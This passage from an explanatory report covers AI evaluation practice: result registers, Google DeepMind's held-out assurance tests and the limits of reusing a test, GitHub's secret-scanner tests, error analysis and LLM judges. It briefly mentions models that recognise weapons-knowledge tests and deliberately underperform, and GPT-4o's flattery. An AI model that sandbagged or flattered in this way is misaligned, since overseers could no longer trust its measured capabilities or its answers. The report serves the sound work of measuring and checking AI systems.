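Running every test after every edit would be slow and expensive, but relying on old results is risky. Srivastava proposes a register that links each result to the exact configuration that produced it, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data. Each entry has an owner and a date for review, and may also have a hard expiry date. It also lists the components that the result depends on and how important each one is. When a component changes, the default response depends on that importance and on the size of the change:

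| Size of the change | To a critical component | To a relevant component | To a peripheral component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |

"Review" means a person confirms that the result still holds. "Retest" means the company can't use the result for new decisions until it has run the test again, but can keep running the system on the old result until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the company can no longer rely on the result for anything. If permission to run the system depended on a result that now needs retesting or is invalid, whoever gave the permission must reconsider that permission. Permission can't outlast the hard expiry date of any result it depends on.

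Srivastava illustrates the register with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Four test results support its use. After a major change of model, one result is invalid, another needs retesting, a third needs review, and the fourth still holds because it doesn't depend on the model. A small patch to the system prompt affects none of them.

The last example shows a weakness, because a short addition to the system prompt made Claude Code worse in April. Under the default table, such a patch has no effect on a result if the prompt is classed as relevant, and calls only for a review if the prompt is classed as critical. Anthropic's staff had tested the instruction for weeks and were confident in it, so reviewers might well have let it through. A company can choose stricter rules, and probably should for system prompts.

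The register also works only if someone has listed the right dependencies. Srivastava's list of components doesn't explicitly include the servers, the chips or the software that divides traffic between them. A result that listed the model but not the servers as a dependency would have looked valid throughout August 2025. The rules are more cautious about an entry that lists no dependencies, and require a retest after any change larger than a patch. Many small patches can also add up to a large change, and the proposal leaves each company to set its own limit for that.

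Expiry dates offer some protection against unrecorded changes. This protection matters most to a business that rents a model, because the provider may change its servers without saying so. But under Srivastava's proposal, permissions for the highest-risk group can last up to 90 days, and Anthropic's faults lasted between four and 34 days. A business that waited for its results to expire could have missed all of them. Srivastava also suggests daily checks of important signals, which would have been more likely to catch the faults if the tests were sensitive enough.

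Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the register empirically, that every figure in the refund example is invented, and that the burden of keeping such records at scale is unknown. A company could try the register on past incidents by writing down what its old test results depended on, then checking which results the register would have cancelled before users began to complain. The people listing the dependencies should not know which incidents are in the trial, because they would be more likely to list a server setting if they knew it had caused complaints.

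## Google DeepMind's two sets of tests: one for developers, one for the release decision

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, keeps two sets of tests so that its engineers can't gradually tune a model to the tests used in the release decision. The model team uses development evaluations to improve the model. A separate group runs assurance evaluations, which inform the release decision. The assurance prompts are held out, meaning the model team doesn't see them.

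### Who runs the tests and who reads the results

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes this division clearly.

| | Development evaluations | Assurance evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the model and follow its progress | Inform the release decision |
| Timing | Continuously, during and after training | Usually after a milestone or training run |
| Who runs them | The model's developers | Evaluators outside the model team |
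| What developers learn | Detailed results | High-level findings, but not the prompts |
| Who acts on them | The model's developers | The Responsibility and Safety Council |

Google gives more detail in its guidance for outside developers. Development evaluations measure a model against its launch criteria, using public benchmarks or hostile prompts that target a particular policy. If a change in training makes Gemini produce more hate speech, engineers can read the failed answers and adjust the training before it finishes.

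The card doesn't name the people who write the assurance prompts, but they can't be the model's developers if the prompts are to stay hidden. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal Google DeepMind body, gave the developers guidance on new capabilities during development, then reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions.

OpenAI had no such separation when it used user approval both to train GPT-4o and to justify the April 2025 update. But a held-out test can catch a fault only if it tests for that fault. Gemini's safety policies list six kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update, isn't on the list, so the same model could have passed a held-out test of those policies.

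### What has changed since 2024

The division goes back to the first Gemini report, part of which HackerNoon republished. Assurance evaluations then covered ordinary content policies and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind's summary of its methods and lessons, called for developers to build evaluations into AI development and governance.

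In May 2024, Google introduced a separate procedure for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so Google tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

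The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model first goes to outside users. It also lets Google change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This loses some of the benefit of setting a threshold before seeing the results, though it may be sensible when the original threshold was too cautious.

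Google's public description of ordinary safety testing has become vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release and specialist red teams outside the model team, which pass high-level findings to the developers. It doesn't mention assurance evaluations or the Council, and it doesn't state whether the red teams' prompts stay hidden or who makes the release decision. Google may have kept the old arrangement under new names, but the card doesn't give enough detail to tell.

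The May 2025 card reported low violation rates for child safety but mentioned no required launch threshold. The Gemini 3 Pro card refers to required launch thresholds for child safety, which expert teams had developed, so child safety is now a blocking evaluation.

For Gemini 4, Google has published much more about severe risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other sections cover the model's alignment and whether it recognises tests of weapons knowledge and deliberately does badly on them. Held-out tests can't solve the problem of deliberate underperformance, because a model may realise it is being tested even if it has never seen the test.

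### Why a reused test loses value

A test is only a sample. A model that passes 90% of the prompts in it might pass 88% of all the prompts that the testers could have used. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often a sample can mislead by a given amount. Suppose a tester draws *n* prompts independently and at random, and scores each answer between 0 and 1. The chance that the average score is too high by at least *e* is then no more than exp(−2*ne*²). To keep this chance at or below *d*, the tester needs:

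*n* ≥ ln(1/*d*) / (2*e*²).

A test of one model needs 8,635 prompts for an error of two percentage points (*e* = 0.02) and a risk of one in 1,000 (*d* = 0.001).

If the company tests 32 models, any of them might get a misleadingly high score. Suppose the developers fixed all 32 models before seeing any results. The tester can then divide the total risk equally, so that each model gets 1/32 of it:

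*n* ≥ ln(32/0.001) / (2 × 0.02²), or 12,967 prompts.

In practice, developers see a result before they build the next model. Even if the tester tells them only "pass" or "fail", there are two possible versions of the second model, one for each answer. There are four possible versions of the third model and 2^31 of the 32nd. Adding these up gives 2^32 − 1 possible models, or about 4.3 billion. The developers will build only 32 of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the test has to be large enough for all of them:

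*n* ≥ ln(2^32/0.001) / (2 × 0.02²), or 36,361 prompts.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli et al., 2019) describes ease.ml/ci, a system that tests a model after every change and calculates how many labelled cases the test needs.

An extreme example shows how much a developer can learn from pass-or-fail results. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 true-or-false questions. A developer submits 31 models that answer by arbitrary rules and learns only whether each one got more than half right. The developer reverses the answers of every model that failed, then builds a 32nd model that answers each question by majority vote of the 31. This model would get about half of any new questions right, but it would score about 56% on the hidden test. Honest developers don't do this deliberately, but they do keep changes that pass and drop changes that fail, which can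 have a weaker form of the same effect.

More detailed feedback makes the problem worse. If the tester reports each score to the nearest percentage point, there are 101 possible answers instead of two, and the same guarantee for 32 models takes about 187,000 prompts. This is a good reason for Google to return only high-level findings. But even a short written finding can reveal much more than "pass" or "fail". The cards also don't give the size of the hidden sets or how many times Google has used them.

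ease.ml/ci offers two ways to manage with 12,967 prompts. One is to send the results to somebody other than the developers, who then can't adapt to them. This is close to what Google does when it sends assurance results to a council. The other is to tell the developers the result but replace the test as soon as a model passes. Until then, every answer has been "fail", so there is only one possible version of each next model. After the pass, the developers can have the old test for their own use. A later system, described in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), measures how far a team has already tuned its model to a test.

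These are worst-case bounds, and a company can often use fewer prompts. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any pass rate. If the true pass rate is about 90%, the usual normal approximation gives roughly 2,150 prompts for a single model, instead of 8,635. If the model breaks no rules in the test, 342 prompts are enough to rule out a violation rate of 2% or more at the same level of confidence. The 36,361 bound also assumes that developers exploit every answer as effectively as possible, while most developers are trying to build a better model.

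Reusing a test also takes relatively few extra prompts if a company plans for it. With pass-or-fail answers, each model after the 32nd adds about 870 prompts to the required test size. Writing a new test for each of the 32 models would take about 415,000 prompts for the same overall guarantee.

The bounds assume that the prompts are independent random draws from the uses that matter, so they can still give false confidence if, for example, many prompts are reworded versions of a few attacks. An error of two points is also far too large when measuring rare, dangerous behaviour.

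### What independence costs

Assurance results arrive just before the launch, when developers can only add a filter, train the model a little more, accept the fault or delay. A developer who learns early in training that new data has made Gemini less safe can still remove the data. Development evaluations find many faults sooner, so the assurance team should mostly find what the developers missed.

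High-level findings are also harder to act on. If the assurance team reports that safety has become worse outside English, the developers may not know whether the problem is in Thai, Polish or another language. The team could give them a few hundred of the failed prompts to work from, keep the rest of the test hidden, and write new prompts of the same kind to replace the ones it shared. Writing replacements takes time, so this makes sense only for serious faults.

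Developers also can't correct a hidden test. A researcher was able to inspect CORE-Bench and find that its grader was rejecting correct answers. A similar fault in an assurance test could delay a good model or let a bad one through, and the model team couldn't find it. Somebody outside that team therefore has to read a sample of the answers and check the grades.

Hidden prompts prevent developers from tuning a model to the test, but they don't protect the testers from commercial pressure. The assurance team and the Council both belong to the company that wants to release the model. Banks similarly have employees who did not build a model validate it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that the leading AI companies evaluate their own models and make the final decision themselves. The objection applies to Google too. Even if a separate team honestly reports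 a bad result, the Council can still approve the release.

Publishing the results would at least let outsiders judge the decision, but Google has sometimes published late. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use without a model card. A week earlier, a spokesperson had told the magazine that Google completed its assurance evaluations before the release. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check what the evaluations had found. Mowshowitz later criticised Google for not naming the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3. If Google had named them, they could have confirmed its basic account.

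Google is trying out a stricter form of held-out test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. The trial runs the evaluators' prompts on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment. Google can't see the prompts, and the evaluators can't see the model's weights. Previously, one side had to reveal its prompts or weights, or rely on a contract to protect them.

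This hides the questions from everyone at Google, including the assurance team, but reusing them is still a problem. If Google receives a score after every new version, its developers can adapt to the scores without seeing the prompts. The trial involved one of Google's smaller models and ran on Google's own cloud technology, so it is an early test of the method and not yet a check on the release of a frontier model.

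### Four models in seven weeks

In autumn 2026, Google had little time between releases. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model went first to selected cybersecurity specialists through Google's Fairwind programme. Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October, and Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* the same day. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, for selected users only. The independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

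That is an average of about 16 days between releases. If an independent red team needed three weeks for each model, four models would take 12 weeks of work, so Google would need at least two teams working in parallel. Assurance work can also begin on one model before the previous one is out, but the testers would then be examining a version that may still change.

A hidden test also stops being useful sooner at this pace. If Google tests four candidates on it for each release, it will have tested 32 models after eight releases, which would take just under four months. Google would then need a new test or a larger one.

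The Frontier Safety Framework handles frequent releases by requiring a full assessment for only some of them. After the first release of a new frontier model, Google checks later versions for meaningful new capabilities. It repeats the full assessment if it believes that an improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It compares each later version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the last one released. This is a useful precaution because many small improvements could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment.

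For example, Google DeepMind published the model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) on 2 September, 20 days after the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google had assessed 3.7 Flash fully and found no meaningful increase in the relevant capabilities of 3.8 Flash, so it applied the earlier conclusion to the new model. That is reasonable for a small update, but it would be harder to justify for Carbon, which Artificial Analysis scored nine points above Argon on its general index 15 days after Argon's general release.

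Google has also reused ordinary safety results from an earlier version of a model. When it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, six weeks after the original version, it repeated the assurance evaluation for child safety and some of the cybersecurity tests. For Google's other content policies, the model card gives assurance results only for the March version. Automated development tests on both versions found slightly fewer violations of the text policies in the new one, which makes reusing the March results easier to defend. But this meant the council relied partly on the developers' own tests, and assurance evaluations are meant to avoid that.

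It is unclear how Google handled Carbon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has entries up to 5 November and lists Argon but no other Gemini 4 model, so people using Carbon in its first week had no card to consult. The missing card doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. The framework allows a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment if the appropriate governance body accepts the risk.

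Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline in ordinary safety. In automated tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke content policies in languages other than English 5.4 percentage points more often than 3.7 Flash. Google called this a slight regression and released the model. Its staff had read the flagged answers and found that the overwhelming majority were false alarms or not egregious, and the separate red team found safety similar or better overall. The decision may have been right, but the model card doesn't give the total violation rate or the number of prompts.

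The larger problem is that the automated safety results on the 3.8 Flash card compare the model only with its immediate predecessor. If four releases in a row each added 1.5 points to the violation rate, the rate would rise by six points in total, although each step might look acceptable. Readers can't add up the changes from successive cards, because Google keeps improving its tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable. Google could solve this by running one older model through the current tests at every release. It made a similar comparison in May 2025, when it compared both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

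## Product teams: turning test results into product and design decisions

Google's assurance team gives developers only high-level findings so that they can't tune a model to the test. A product team needs much more detail, because a summary isn't enough to fix a fault. Its staff have to look at individual failures, work out what went wrong and decide which failures matter most.

### GitHub's test of a secret scanner

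GitHub's secret scanning looks for passwords, keys and tokens that programmers have left in their code by mistake. Many strings only look like secrets, and every false alarm wastes a programmer's time, so GitHub and a Microsoft security team tried having a language model examine each suspected secret before the programmer gets an alert. According to GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, the model is given only a few pieces of context, such as whether the program later uses the string to log in to a database, because whole files would add cost and distracting material.

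*How to evaluate LLMs before production* (Wakabayashi and Chen, 2026) explains how the team tested this system. The team started with a product question, which was whether the model could remove false alarms without hiding too many real secrets. Answering it requires measuring both precision, the share of alerts that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that still produce an alert. The team wanted to cut false alarms as much as possible, but a version could advance only if recall fell by no more than a limit set beforehand. Speed, cost and reliability also had to be acceptable.

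The limit matters because precision can be high while real secrets go unreported. Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 strings, of which 400 are real secrets, so its precision is 40%. A model then removes 95% of the false alarms and 3% of the real ones. That leaves 388 real alerts and 30 false ones, which raises precision to 93%, but nobody is warned about the other 12 exposed secrets.

The team kept its test cases close to real code, in which several secret-like strings may appear near each other. These cases showed that the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation of the wrong string, which a tidier test would have missed. The team also had to interpret the records of past alerts with care. A programmer may close an alert because it was false, but also because they have replaced the password, have accepted the risk or need to get on with other work. If a test treats every closed alert as a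 false alarm, it penalises a model for correctly recognising a real password that somebody has since replaced. Wakabayashi and Chen recommend checking important or ambiguous cases by hand.

The team reran the test after every meaningful change and made only one major change at a time, so it could tell whether a new prompt or a new model had caused an improvement. Team members also read samples of the errors and sorted them by whether they came from the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label, since each source needs a different fix.

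In an earlier test, the system removed 75.76% of alerts that customers had confirmed as false, against a target of 65%. Because the test contained only false alarms, it couldn't measure recall, and a model that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. In August, Wakabayashi and Chen reported a 95% reduction on their offline dataset, with recall within the limit. They don't publish the limit or the size of the dataset, so outsiders can't work out how many real secrets the model would hide. The two tests may also have used different data, so the rise from 76% to 95% may not be entirely due to improvements in the system. The team judged the evidence good enough for an online experiment, a smaller step than a full release.

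GitHub announced another model in October. *GitHub's model for secret detection* (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026) reports that this purpose-built classifier cut median scanning time by 86% and raised a measure called weighted acceptance by 11.5%. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that GitHub used ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text, which costs less to run. Speed and cost had been limits on a new version in August, but by October they were among the main reasons to change models.

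### From session records to a list of failures

Reading and sorting errors is called error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, consider it the most important activity in evaluation because it shows a team which tests to write. They teach a paid course on the subject, so they have an interest in presenting it as important, but GitHub's team also relied on error analysis.

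In this method, someone who understands the users reads records of at least 30 real sessions and writes free-form notes on anything that looks wrong. The reader then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the notes in it. An AI assistant can then search for more examples, which the reader accepts or rejects. The reader continues through about 100 varied sessions, or more if later sessions still reveal new failures.

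An AI assistant that joins in too early may influence the reader's judgement or blur an important distinction. Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, gives the example of users who complain about lag. A model might file these complaints under "performance issues", and the team would then miss that slow replies are a separate problem. The notes should also include faults that have nothing to do with the model. If a shop's assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but has no way to provide a tracking link, that is still a failure for the customer.

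In an invented example of the method, a clinic has an assistant that books appointments by text message. Staff read a random sample of 400 real sessions from one month and find failures in 48. The sample has to be random to show how common each failure is, because reading only sessions that led to complaints would make failures look much more common.

| Most serious failure in the session | Sessions | Share | 95% interval |
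|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmation: the patient is told of a booking that doesn't exist | 20 | 5% | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| Wrong slot: the booking is for a different time or doctor | 16 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.4% |
| Confusing message | 8 | 2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| Disclosure of another patient's details | 4 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.5% |

Husain and Shankar suggest noting the first failure in a session, since early errors often cause later ones. That helps an engineer find the cause, but it could hide a disclosure that came after a confusing message. The clinic therefore files each session under its most serious failure.

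The intervals show how far the true rates could plausibly be from the rates in the sample. For disclosures, the lower end is the rate at which four or more cases would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would. The table gives little reason to think that false confirmations are more common than wrong slots. If the two were equally common, a gap at least as large as 20 to 16 would occur by chance about 62% of the time.

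### Why people change their criteria

People often discover what they want from a product while they are grading its output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this effect criteria drift. The paper describes nine practitioners who used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and builds graders for them, to check a model's descriptions of well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. As the participants graded more answers, they changed the meaning of some criteria and added or dropped others. Two graded some answers before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that the prompt didn't contain. Another participant, who had chosen criteria before grading, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

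That was a small study of one simple task with an old model, GPT-3.5, but newer interviews suggest the same thing. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, in fields from health care to law enforcement. Thirteen had trouble defining what to measure or what counted as good, and one said she didn't know what good looked like until the product was in use.

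At the clinic, the reviewer might initially pass sessions in which the assistant asks for a date of birth twice. By the sixtieth session, she has seen several patients give up at that point and decides to count the repeated question as confusing. She then has to regrade the earlier sessions, or confusing messages will seem to become more common halfway through the sample when only her standard has changed. OpenAI froze its graders before making its deployment forecasts to avoid the same problem.

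The main advantage of a release check is that people can't relax its standard once they have seen the results. Changing the criteria conflicts with this, because a team that can redefine failure can also exclude an inconvenient failure. The team can avoid this problem by revising the criteria on one set of sessions, freezing them, and then grading a fresh set for the release decision.

Criteria drift also bears on a disagreement about when to write tests. Anthropic recommends writing them before the product can pass them, because this forces a team to state what it wants. Otherwise, two engineers can read the same specification and imagine different behaviour in an unusual case. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, except for constraints that are clear from the start, since a team can't predict most of the ways a language model will fail and may waste effort on failures that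 never occur. The clinic should write a test for disclosures before it launches anything, but it can't sensibly write a full test for confusing messages until it has seen what confuses people.

### Graders and how to check them

Once a failure has a clear definition, the team can build a grader for it. A computer program is the best choice when a fixed rule can identify the failure. For example, a program can find false confirmations by checking the clinic's calendar for the appointment that the assistant confirmed. The software's call to the calendar can succeed and still book the wrong patient. *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025) advises reviewers to ask "Has an appointment been made?" rather than whether the call succeeded.

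Ready-made scores are a poor substitute. ROUGE, for example, counts how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, as El Filali and Bedar explain. ROUGE would score "Your appointment is now confirmed" and "Your appointment is not confirmed" as very similar.

Deciding whether a message is confusing requires judgement, so the clinic might use a second AI model as the grader. Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each kind of failure, with each judge answering only "pass" or "fail". On a scale from one to five, people disagree about the difference between a three and a four, and they often choose the middle to avoid a decision. Anthropic prefers to give partial credit on tasks with several parts, because an assistant that identifies a customer correctly but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at the first step. A team can get much the same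 information from a separate pass-or-fail check on each part. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, so that it doesn't have to guess.

A team that uses an AI judge needs to test the judge too. Husain and Shankar advise having a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure. The team puts a few in the judge's instructions, uses just under half to improve the judge, and saves the rest for a final check. It then calculates the true positive rate, which is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the true negative rate, which is the share of good sessions that it passes.

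A judge can score well on both figures even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose the clinic's judge flags 80% of sessions that contain a confusing message and passes 95% of the others. If 2% of sessions contain a confusing message, that is 200 out of 10,000, and the judge flags 160 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 sessions. About three quarters of its 650 flags are false alarms, and the failure rate based on those flags is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

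The clinic can correct the rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong:

true rate = (flagged rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

= (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02.

In practice, the clinic won't know the error rates that precisely. If the judge passes 38 of 40 good sessions in the final check, its true negative rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. If the rate were 93.5%, false alarms would account for every flag. So before the clinic reports a rate for a rare failure, it should have people read some of the flagged sessions and some of the unflagged ones.

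Finding enough examples is also hard when failures are rare. If 2% of sessions contain a confusing message, a reviewer would have to read about 2,500 random sessions to find 50. The clinic can find them faster by searching for signs of trouble, such as patients who repeat a question, or it can make some up. These examples are useful for checking a judge, but they can't be used to estimate how common the failure is.

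*Who Validates the Validators?* shows that unchecked graders can perform poorly. On summaries of calls between doctors and patients, the graders that EvalGen chose caught 33% of the bad outputs. On product descriptions they caught 73%, but they also rejected 39% of the good ones. Today's models are much stronger, so a current judge may do far better, but a team can find out only by comparing the judge's grades with people's.

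Wakabayashi and Chen use a judge mainly to decide which cases people should review. It handles clear, low-risk cases, and people review those where it is unsure, where it disagrees with the label or where a mistake would be serious. They also recommend regularly reviewing some of the cases where the judge was confident, since it can still be wrong. Coding agents can now help with much of this work. For example, *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) provides instructions that agents can follow to build a tool for reviewing sessions or to compare a judge with human labels.

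### Results that lead to a repair

A test result is of little use if nobody knows what to do about it. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning results into improvements. One asked her colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether answers come from the customer's own documents. The best reply she got was "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would make them withdraw the product.

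Part of the difficulty is technical, because an average score doesn't show which part of the product caused the bad answers. Timing matters too. Another participant said that when problems turned up late in development, colleagues launched anyway and promised to deal with them later. The study relies on interviews from early 2025 in which people described their own work, so it can't show how common these problems are now.

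Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding early how each part might fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. They also recommend keeping a shared record of what reviewers learn and changing one thing at a time, as GitHub's team did. One participant's company linked every test to a product requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product did not meet.

Suppose an engineer reads the clinic's 20 false confirmations and finds that 14 happened because the calendar took too long to respond and the assistant assumed the booking had gone through. The fix is to withhold the confirmation until the calendar returns a booking number, which requires no new model and perhaps no new prompt. The engineer then adds a regression test that makes the calendar respond too late, and runs it after every change.

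A regression test for one fault can encourage the opposite fault. Anthropic had this problem with web search and had to test both questions that needed a search and questions Claude could answer without one. If the clinic tests only whether the assistant withholds other people's details, engineers may end up with an assistant that refuses to tell patients about their own appointments. The tests should include both kinds of request.

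The collection of tests will grow, and some will stop finding failures. Husain and Shankar would keep running a cheap program that checks the calendar, even if it always passes. They would run an expensive AI judge less often, or stop using it, unless the failure it checks for would be very serious.

### Who decides what counts as good

Husain and Shankar want one person, usually a product manager or an expert in the field, to have the final word on quality. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". For a mental health chatbot, it might be a psychologist. A single judge applies one standard and can settle arguments quickly, but Husain and Shankar accept that large or multinational companies may need several.

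Interviews by van der Maden and colleagues show the problem this arrangement is meant to solve. At one company, designers and product managers were discussing users' experience while engineers had something quite different in mind. The group settled on groundedness because it was the measure people rejected least. A single decision-maker could have chosen a measure for a better reason.

But a single judge can be consistently wrong. Another team in the study gave its chatbot to a younger Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers had not noticed this, and one judge from that team would probably have approved the same messages every time.

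A second reviewer can reveal such differences by grading some of the sessions independently. The two should not rely on the simple percentage of agreement. Suppose each of them fails 10 of the same 100 messages, but they agree on only five of those failures. They agree on 90 messages in total, which sounds high. If they had failed 10 messages each at random, though, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, which Husain and Shankar recommend when several people grade, measures agreement beyond chance:

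κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The reviewers achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so they probably need a clearer definition of "confusing". Anthropic applies a similar standard to each test, which should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently.

At Anthropic, a central team owns the testing software and product staff write most of the tests. This arrangement can still have a single final judge, because building the tools and setting the standard are separate jobs. But the central team shouldn't set the standard merely because it owns the tools. Husain and Shankar warn that teams using shared platforms are tempted to adopt whatever general scores the platforms offer, such as "helpfulness", without checking that these scores reveal real problems.

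Microsoft's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* argues that user researchers should also help design evaluations. It describes an AI agent that warns staff about problems with sales orders. In the first tests, each problem affected only one order, which made the tests easy to build. User researchers found that staff usually work on several linked orders at once, so the tests left out the hardest decisions. In another case, a team treated long chatbot sessions as a sign of success until interviews showed that people stayed longer because they were confused. After the team began measuring completed tasks instead, repeated questions fell by nearly a third within two sprints (short periods of development work).

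These examples come from Microsoft's own design staff, who have an interest in the conclusion. They don't name the products or compare the teams with others that had no researcher. Still, a single expert reading session records could easily miss both faults. A record shows that a patient took four minutes to answer, but not whether she was looking for her glasses or wondering what the question meant.

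The clinic could reasonably combine these arrangements. Its reception manager knows what a correct booking looks like and can make the final decision on the first two failures in the table. A user researcher should watch some patients use the assistant before anyone defines what counts as a confusing message. Disclosures should go to the person responsible for privacy, because a product manager with a launch date to meet shouldn't be able to decide that four disclosures are acceptable.

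### One result for four readers

The overall success rate in the clinic's sample is 352 out of 400, or 88%. This figure is almost useless to most of the people who need the results, because it counts a badly worded message and a breach of confidentiality as equal failures. Husain and Shankar also advise against weighting the failures to produce a better single score. A rise from 3.2 to 3.7 looks encouraging but doesn't show what improved. They suggest explaining what changed, why it probably happened and what should come next. The clinic therefore needs a different note for each reader.

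The note to product staff should set priorities:

> We should fix the disclosures before the next release, although they are the rarest failure. Then we should fix the false confirmations, because patients will travel to appointments that don't exist. A late response from the calendar explains 14 of the 20. Wrong slots come next, and we don't yet know their cause.

This order is based on seriousness because we can't tell from the sample whether false confirmations or wrong slots are more common. The product manager can also estimate how much a fix would improve the success rate. Eliminating all 20 false confirmations would raise it to at most 93%. The gain may be smaller because some of those sessions could also contain a confusing message, which would then count as their most serious failure.

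Designers need the messages themselves more than the number:

> Here are the eight sessions with confusing messages, including the patients' replies. In five of them, the assistant offered a new time without saying clearly that the old booking still stood. Please also read the 14 false confirmations in which "You're all set" appeared before the calendar had responded.

Eight sessions are enough to suggest a better wording but far too few to prove that it works. The designer could show the old and new messages to a handful of patients and ask each one when their appointment is. Eight is probably an undercount, because the reviewers know how the assistant works and may understand messages that would puzzle a patient.

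For compliance staff, the four disclosures are incidents as well as statistics:

> The assistant disclosed another patient's details in 4 of 400 randomly chosen sessions (1%; 95% interval 0.3% to 2.5%). The attached record gives the assistant's version, the dates, the definition we used, the reviewer and the four session numbers. We have not yet searched the other sessions from that month.

If the assistant handles 10,000 sessions a month, the interval implies between about 30 and 250 disclosures. The clinic has found four and has to look for the rest. The interval assumes the cases are independent. If three of the four involved relatives who share a phone number, the uncertainty is larger, but the engineers have a good idea where to look.

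A second clean sample would be limited evidence that the repair worked. If the true rate had only fallen to 0.3%, the clinic would still have about a 30% chance of finding no disclosures in another 400 sessions. It would do better to stop the assistant from opening any record except that of the patient whose identity it has checked, and then test deliberately with shared phone numbers. The compliance record should name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

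Marketing staff will probably want to use the 88%. With the usual approximation, its 95% interval is

0.88 ± 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or about 85% to 91%.

Their note should set out what this supports:

> You can say that in a review of 400 randomly chosen sessions in May, the assistant completed 88% without any of the four faults we looked for, but not "over 90%", "more accurate than a receptionist" or "secure".

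The true rate might be above 90%, but the sample doesn't show this. The clinic did not measure how often receptionists make mistakes, and the disclosures contradict any claim of security. The 88% also applies only to this clinic and to the version that ran in May. If engineers expect their repairs to raise it to 93%, marketing staff have to wait for a new sample before they use the higher figure. Advertising law may require evidence for whatever they publish. They shouldn't advertise even the 88% until the clinic has fixed the disclosure problem. A patient who reads that figure will probably assume that the other 12% had trouble booking, and won't suspect that the assistant gave some people's details to strangers.

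## Banks and medical devices: independent validation and changes approved in advance

A clinic can decide for itself who may stop a release over four disclosures, but banks and makers of medical devices answer to regulators. In their approach to testing, US regulators have focused on who checks a model and what power that person has in banking, and on which later changes a maker may introduce without asking for approval again in medicine.

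### Developer, validator and auditor

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, is a short letter summarising the guidance, and the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) contains the full text.

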